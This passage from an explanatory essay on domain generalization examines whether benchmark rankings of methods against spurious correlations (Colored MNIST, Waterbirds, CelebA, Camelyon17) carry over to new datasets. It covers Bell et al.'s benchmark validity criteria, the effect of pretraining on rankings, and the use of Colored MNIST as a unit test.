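If no single ranking holds everywhere, one could look for the benchmark that most resembles the new problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried this with image and text datasets. They first compared published results and found that methods often rank differently on different benchmarks. For example, the best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs in different settings. They report that rankings also differ between the WILDS datasets, but the WILDS baselines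 cover only a few methods, so those correlations are very uncertain.

They then set three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM has to fail on some groups of examples. They measure this by how much ERM's accuracy varies between groups, where a group combines a label with a value of the spurious attribute.
- The benchmark has to separate methods, so the accuracy on the worst group must differ from one method to another.
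- Its ranking has to agree most with those of similar benchmarks and less with those of dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another that gives each group equal total weight, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

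A high $K$ means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Unlike the correlation between feature and label, $K$ also depends on whether the model can use the feature. A network that receives only grey images cannot use colour, however strongly colour correlates with the label.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM between groups (points) | Spread between methods (points) | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
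|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Colored MNIST meets the first requirement better than any other benchmark in the study and separates methods about as well as the best of them. It does less well on the third requirement, because its agreement with other benchmarks depends only moderately on how similar they are. A similar $K$ is therefore a weaker sign that its ranking will carry over to a new dataset than it would be for Waterbirds.

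But this is a different test from the one in Arjovsky's experiment. The methods in Bell's study can use group labels that identify the images with a misleading colour, so they don't have to learn that colour is unstable. Group DRO's scores show how much this matters. It scored 32.5% on the reversed domain in Ye's experiment, where it can only give more weight to whole domains, and 70.8% on the worst group in Bell's, where it can give more weight to the images with a misleading colour. These results would seem contradictory to a reader who saw only the names of the method and dataset.

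For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues advise calculating $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new. The closest benchmark led to the best choice on five of them, counting one tie. By our calculation from their results, however, following the advice improved worst-group accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 points over choosing the method with the best average on all benchmarks. Choosing the method with the best average on the valid benchmarks alone would have been about half a point better than using the closest benchmark.

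Most of that shortfall comes from MetaShift, where the method was chosen by its results on Colored MNIST, the closest valid benchmark. The best method on Colored MNIST was LISA, which mixes images. LISA reached 72.3% on MetaShift's worst group, while ReSample, which draws images from each group equally often and has the best average over valid benchmarks, reached 80.0%. The two datasets' values of $K$ were 0.18 and 0.80, so the closest benchmark wasn't very close. The advice needs a maximum distance, beyond which an average over several valid benchmarks is safer.

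The study doesn't include Camelyon17, and $K$ wouldn't help much there. With hospitals as the groups, the classes are already balanced within each group, so reweighting would mostly equalize the influence of the three training hospitals. $K$ would probably be near zero even if the network relied heavily on stain colour.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a theoretical reason for grouping datasets in this way. It argues that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds favour methods that use group labels or match simple statistics, because the spurious signal in these datasets is simple and changes strongly. The conditions these methods need are less fully met when shifts are subtle and spread over many features, which it describes as typical of DomainBed. Ye's results on CelebA don't fully fit this argument, since the specialized methods hardly beat ERM. Those methods had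 no labels for the misleading attribute, which could explain the difference.

The same paper shows that a ranking can carry over while the lead shrinks. On its version of Colored MNIST, IRM scored 72.0% and ERM 69.0% with 500 training images, and 91.0% and 90.0% with 2,000. IRM is ahead in both cases, as it was in 2019, but by three points and one point instead of nearly 50. With five seeds each, neither lead is statistically significant. For someone deciding whether to use IRM, the size of the lead matters more than the ranking.

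### Better methods or better pretraining?

A ranking can also change when researchers use different pretrained weights. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, point out that recent methods combine features from web-scale pretraining with features learned from the training domains. Benchmark results have improved greatly, but it is unclear whether the fine-tuning methods have improved or only the pretraining has.

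On Camelyon17, most of the improvement comes from pretraining. CORAL ranked last among networks trained from random weights but second in a later comparison of pretrained networks. A ranking obtained with one set of starting weights is therefore weak evidence of how methods would rank with another, even on data from the same hospitals.

Yu and colleagues note that the standard definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but doesn't mention pretrained weights. Two methods can therefore both meet the definition even if only one started from a network pretrained on images much like the test data.

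*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) studies this problem with natural images and renditions, such as drawings. It concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" and that the difficulties of the ImageNet era remain. If so, a high score on sketches may show that sketches were common in pretraining, and it wouldn't carry over to a domain missing from the pretraining data.

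### Colored MNIST as a unit test

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for keeping Colored MNIST as a kind of unit test, which in software development checks one function on a small input whose correct output is known. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, we know in advance from how Colored MNIST is built which feature will generalize. It has one misleading cue, one stable cue and a known ceiling of 75%. If a method meant to find unstable features by comparing domains still follows colour here, even with settings chosen on the test domain, there is little reason to expect it to find an unstable feature among thousands in tissue images.

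Failing Colored MNIST is a reason to reject a method only if the method is meant to stop a model from relying on a misleading feature such as colour. Stain jitter and pretrained features brought the largest gains at the Camelyon17 test hospital, but we can't expect either to pass Colored MNIST, where the rules forbid altering the colours and good features alone don't stop ERM from relying on colour. A hospital that rejected every technique that fails Colored MNIST would lose both.

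The 16 methods that Ye and colleagues tested include less drastic examples. ERDG, which uses an entropy penalty, had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17, 95.5%, but scored only 31.6% on Colored MNIST. Its lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is just 0.8 points, measured at a single hospital, and the best of 15 methods usually owes some of its score to chance. Still, its poor result on Colored MNIST is no reason to expect that lead to disappear.

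A method designed to find unstable features can fail for reasons other than its main idea. IRMv1, for example, failed from a random start but largely ignored colour when given frozen features that contained both colour and digit shape. Before counting a failure against a method's main idea, it makes sense to try the method on such features and with oracle selection. If it still relies on colour, the idea is probably at fault.

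Methods like PI, which simply avoid the easiest cue, fail on a second version of Colored MNIST in which shape is the stronger cue. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that passes could still rely on another property of the dataset, such as having exactly two cues.

A method can also have a real ability that helps little on other data. *Understanding Domain Generalization* examines how well methods handle wrong labels, which make up a quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST. It shows that several domain generalization methods can still learn invariant features despite such noise, where ERM would rely on spurious ones. The researchers then compared the methods on synthetic and real datasets with added label noise. They found no clear evidence that robustness to noise improves performance in general, and they suggest that real data may rarely satisfy the theory's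 conditions.

Like a unit test, Colored MNIST is better suited to checking whether a method passes than to ranking the methods that do. Once several methods have largely stopped using colour, as IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr did on frozen features, the remaining differences in their scores mostly reflect how well each network recognises digits. Those differences don't help in choosing a method for tissue slides.
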